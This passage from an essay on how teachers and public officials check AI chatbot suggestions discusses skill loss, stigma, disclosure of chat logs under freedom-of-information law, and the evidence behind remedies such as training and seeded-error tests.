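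These can be good uses of AI, but a teacher who is unsure how to pronounce a word will not easily notice wrong advice about it. The school could require one more level of review when the owner is new to a subject. For example, a teacher new to physics could have a colleague check the answer key even for a lesson that an experienced physics teacher would review alone.

Someone who knows the subject may still not know the tool. In *AI as a Teaching Partner*, Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues (2025) worked with 21 teachers in Washington State who helped shape an AI classroom tool while using it. Nearly all were experienced at designing lessons, but about a quarter had never used AI for teaching. Teachers with previous AI experience tried more activities and felt more confident about using the tool again, while those without it typically made one attempt and reported difficulties.

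So the people best able to catch a chatbot's mistakes may not be the ones using it most. A school can pair a newcomer who uses AI readily with an experienced colleague who doesn't, so that the newcomer can help with the tool and the colleague can help catch its mistakes. The study relied on teachers' own reports, and four of its nine authors worked for the tool's maker, so it is weak evidence about how well either group would review a chatbot's suggestions.

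### Whether reliance weakens judgement

Many people fear that reviewers who rely on AI will lose the skill they need to check it. *Fault Lines* (2026), based on interviews in the British public sector, quotes a participant who worried that AI was "eating into critical thinking skills". Another described a social worker who used Copilot to summarise an assessment and, on reading the summary, found that it said something completely different. Had she not read it, the person might not have received the right care plan. The interviews record officials' worries about losing skill but don't measure whether they have lost any.

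There appear to be no direct measurements of skill loss among teachers or officials. The closest evidence concerns pupils. EdTech Hub cites a study in which students who lost access to GPT-4 performed 17% worse than students who had never had it. But those students were still learning, while a teacher with 20 years of practice already has the skill. EdTech Hub also mentions a 2026 study by Sungu and colleagues suggesting that pupils can do worse when teachers leave too much of the thinking behind their materials to AI, but this doesn't show that the teachers became less capable.

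A reviewer who starts missing more errors may have lost skill or may be paying less attention. A school can tell which by giving teachers a short test without AI at the start and end of the year, such as finding the mistakes in ten worked answers. If they do as well as before on the test but catch fewer errors in AI drafts, the problem is probably attention. If both results get worse, they may be losing skill. Colleagues who rarely use AI should take the same tests, because results can also change for reasons unrelated to AI.

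Writing some lessons by hand may help teachers keep their skills, but there is no good evidence yet on how many they would need to write.

### Relief, stigma and professional status

The teachers Dangol and colleagues interviewed welcomed relief from paperwork and exhaustion. Some described AI as a way to avoid burnout, and one said it had greatly reduced her stress. They also worried that it would displace the parts of teaching that gave them their professional identity, and one asked, "If AI's doing all this work, then what am I doing?"

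Many also feared that others would see AI use as cheating. A pupil caught one teacher using ChatGPT and told him so, and another teacher expected some parents to be very upset if they found out. This reluctance differs from algorithm aversion because it concerns how using AI makes the teacher look, and not only whether its advice is good. It hinders review because a teacher who hides her use of AI can't ask a colleague to check the result.

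Support from managers and colleagues made teachers more open to using AI. After the district encouraged its use, a science teacher kept using it because she no longer expected to get into trouble. Another teacher showed a colleague what he had been trying and ended up running a training session for the school. But encouraging teachers to use a tool doesn't tell them how to review its suggestions, and the district still had no formal policy in spring 2025, more than a year after it began promoting an AI platform.

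Professional pride can also lead teachers to review more. Several said it was unacceptable to use a lesson without going through it, and one always edited AI text to make it sound like her. A plan that sounds like the teacher can still contain a wrong answer, so the school should ask what she checked as well as what she rewrote. All 22 teachers had responded to an email about the study, so they may have been more interested in AI than their colleagues.

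Teachers elsewhere are also using AI before they have the support they want. EdTech Hub surveyed more than 800 teachers in 29 low- and middle-income countries before starting a series of trials. In November 2025, it reported that 82% already used AI, although only 45% had reliable electricity, internet and devices at school. The teachers wanted formal guidance and training led by other teachers. These figures may not hold for richer countries, and they don't show how often teachers used AI or whether they checked its output.

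### Chat logs and freedom-of-information law

A decision record helps colleagues examine a review, but it can also embarrass the person who wrote it. In 2025 *New Scientist* used a freedom-of-information request to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary. AlgorithmWatch reports that the government released seven fairly simple questions, including which podcasts he should appear on and what "digital inclusion" means. The government later rejected requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

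AlgorithmWatch tried something similar in Germany. The digital ministry replied that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in his official role. But he had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often used them for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. The two statements are consistent only if a minister's thinking about his work does not count as official use. An official could make the same distinction and keep her exploratory questions on a private account.

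The possibility of release might make officials more careful about what they type, but it might also push them towards using AI without recording it. Neither effect seems to have been measured, and the Kyle case can't show which is larger. AlgorithmWatch quotes a 2025 paper by Tangi and colleagues that describes undocumented use of AI in public administration as already widespread. Convenience and a lack of rules could be enough to explain that, without any fear of release.

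Reviewing a chatbot's advice well can produce the logs that are most embarrassing if disclosed. An official who asks a chatbot for the strongest case against her minister's congestion charge is doing her job, but a newspaper could present the answer as her department's secret doubts. In a swap test, she states opposite preferences in two chats. She should label such chats as tests when she runs them and keep them with the decision record, which gives her actual reasons. Her department should tell her beforehand which chats it keeps, for how long, and who handles requests for them.

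A department can look for signs of a chilling effect by comparing the number of chats on its official accounts with the number of decision records. If officials hold 200 chats in both the month before and the month after a widely reported release, but their records fall from 40 to 20, they are probably documenting less. If the chats also fall to 100, some officials may have moved to private accounts, and the department could ask about this in an anonymous survey.

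In schools, disclosure is more likely to involve parents than journalists. If the school stated that its teachers may draft lessons with AI and must check them, individual teachers would not have to confess to using it. AlgorithmWatch's own article gives an example of a specific disclosure. According to its closing note, one author used AI for research, developing arguments and writing, while the other used it only for a final check and had the last word in disputes.

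### Hierarchy, deadlines and small schools

Review is hardest when the person using the AI is senior to the person who should check its suggestions. Staff may feel unable to ask a minister which of his ideas came from a chatbot. In the American school district, a teacher did not realise that her principal was using AI until the tone of his messages changed. A department can reduce this problem by requiring a decision record for every shortlist, whoever wrote it.

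Vague rules make it easier to skip the check before a deadline. AlgorithmWatch points out that the UK government's AI Playbook tells officials to review AI outputs but assumes they can identify what the AI contributed. Germany's federal guidelines call for human oversight but leave authorities to decide which steps can use AI. An official with an hour left is likely to choose the quickest reading of "review". Her team should agree in advance what to do when time runs out. For example, they could remove any unchecked AI claims before the brief goes to the minister.

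Decisions about which tool to buy can also limit reviewers, who often have no say in them. While Britain's Cabinet Office was moving to Google's Gemini, the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT accounts for 2,500 civil servants. A checker who knows how one model fails may therefore have to learn about another after changing departments. Before signing a contract, a buyer could ask for:

- a way to hide suggestions until the reviewer has written a first view
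- an exportable history of prompts, outputs and model versions
- notice before the provider changes the model
- a test account in which the school or department can plant errors.

In a small school, the only physics teacher may have no colleague who can check her physics. She and the physics teacher at a neighbouring school could check each other's lessons. She may find it easier to tell him what she was unsure about because he doesn't manage her, but he doesn't know her pupils. Her own head teacher can still ask which answers she worked out herself and why the lesson suits the class. Neither arrangement has been tested, and both need time in the timetable.

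### Which remedies have evidence

Some of the remedies that schools and governments most often consider have more evidence behind them than others, but hardly any of that evidence shows that they help teachers or officials catch more errors.

| Remedy | What the evidence shows | What is still only a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Training | People who knew how often an AI was wrong made fewer mistakes in a laboratory task | A course that improves review in a school or ministry |
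| Protected time | With 30 minutes, people tended to write better essays if they began without AI | Reserving hours for review in the working week |
| Involving staff in choosing the tool | Teachers' comments changed how developers designed tools | Expecting the resulting tools to let fewer errors through |
| Protecting reasoned overrides | Mock jurors blamed a doctor less when he had formed his own view first | Expecting reviewers to reject more bad advice under such a rule |

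Training also takes time. Liu and colleagues asked teachers for 5–10 hours a week over seven weeks, or 35–70 hours in total. Even five hours a week is more than the 4.5 hours that the average American teacher has for planning, although the hours in the study included preparing and teaching lessons. The researchers paid the teachers, but four of the 25 they recruited withdrew at the start because they didn't have time. A school that wants every teacher to take part would probably need much shorter training.

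South Korea shows what can happen when teachers have little say. EdTech Hub describes a $70 million programme to bring AI textbooks to every school by 2025, but fewer than 30% of schools adopted them. In a survey, 87.4% of teachers felt unprepared to use AI and wanted more input and choice. Consulting them might not have saved the programme, since a national project can fail for many reasons.

In Pakistan, the developer Taleemabad sent its design team into schools for a month before building a planning tool. The team had assumed that most teachers taught one grade at a time, but found that some taught up to five at once, and redesigned the tool around this. This is good evidence that involving teachers can make a tool fit their work. It is weaker evidence that involving them improves review, because teachers who help design a tool may trust it more and check it less.

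A school district could test these remedies with the seeded errors it already uses to measure review. It might protect reasoned overrides in a randomly chosen half of its schools, then give teachers in all of them the same mix of flawed and sound suggestions. The protection would be working if teachers in the protected schools rejected more of the flawed suggestions without also rejecting more of the sound ones.
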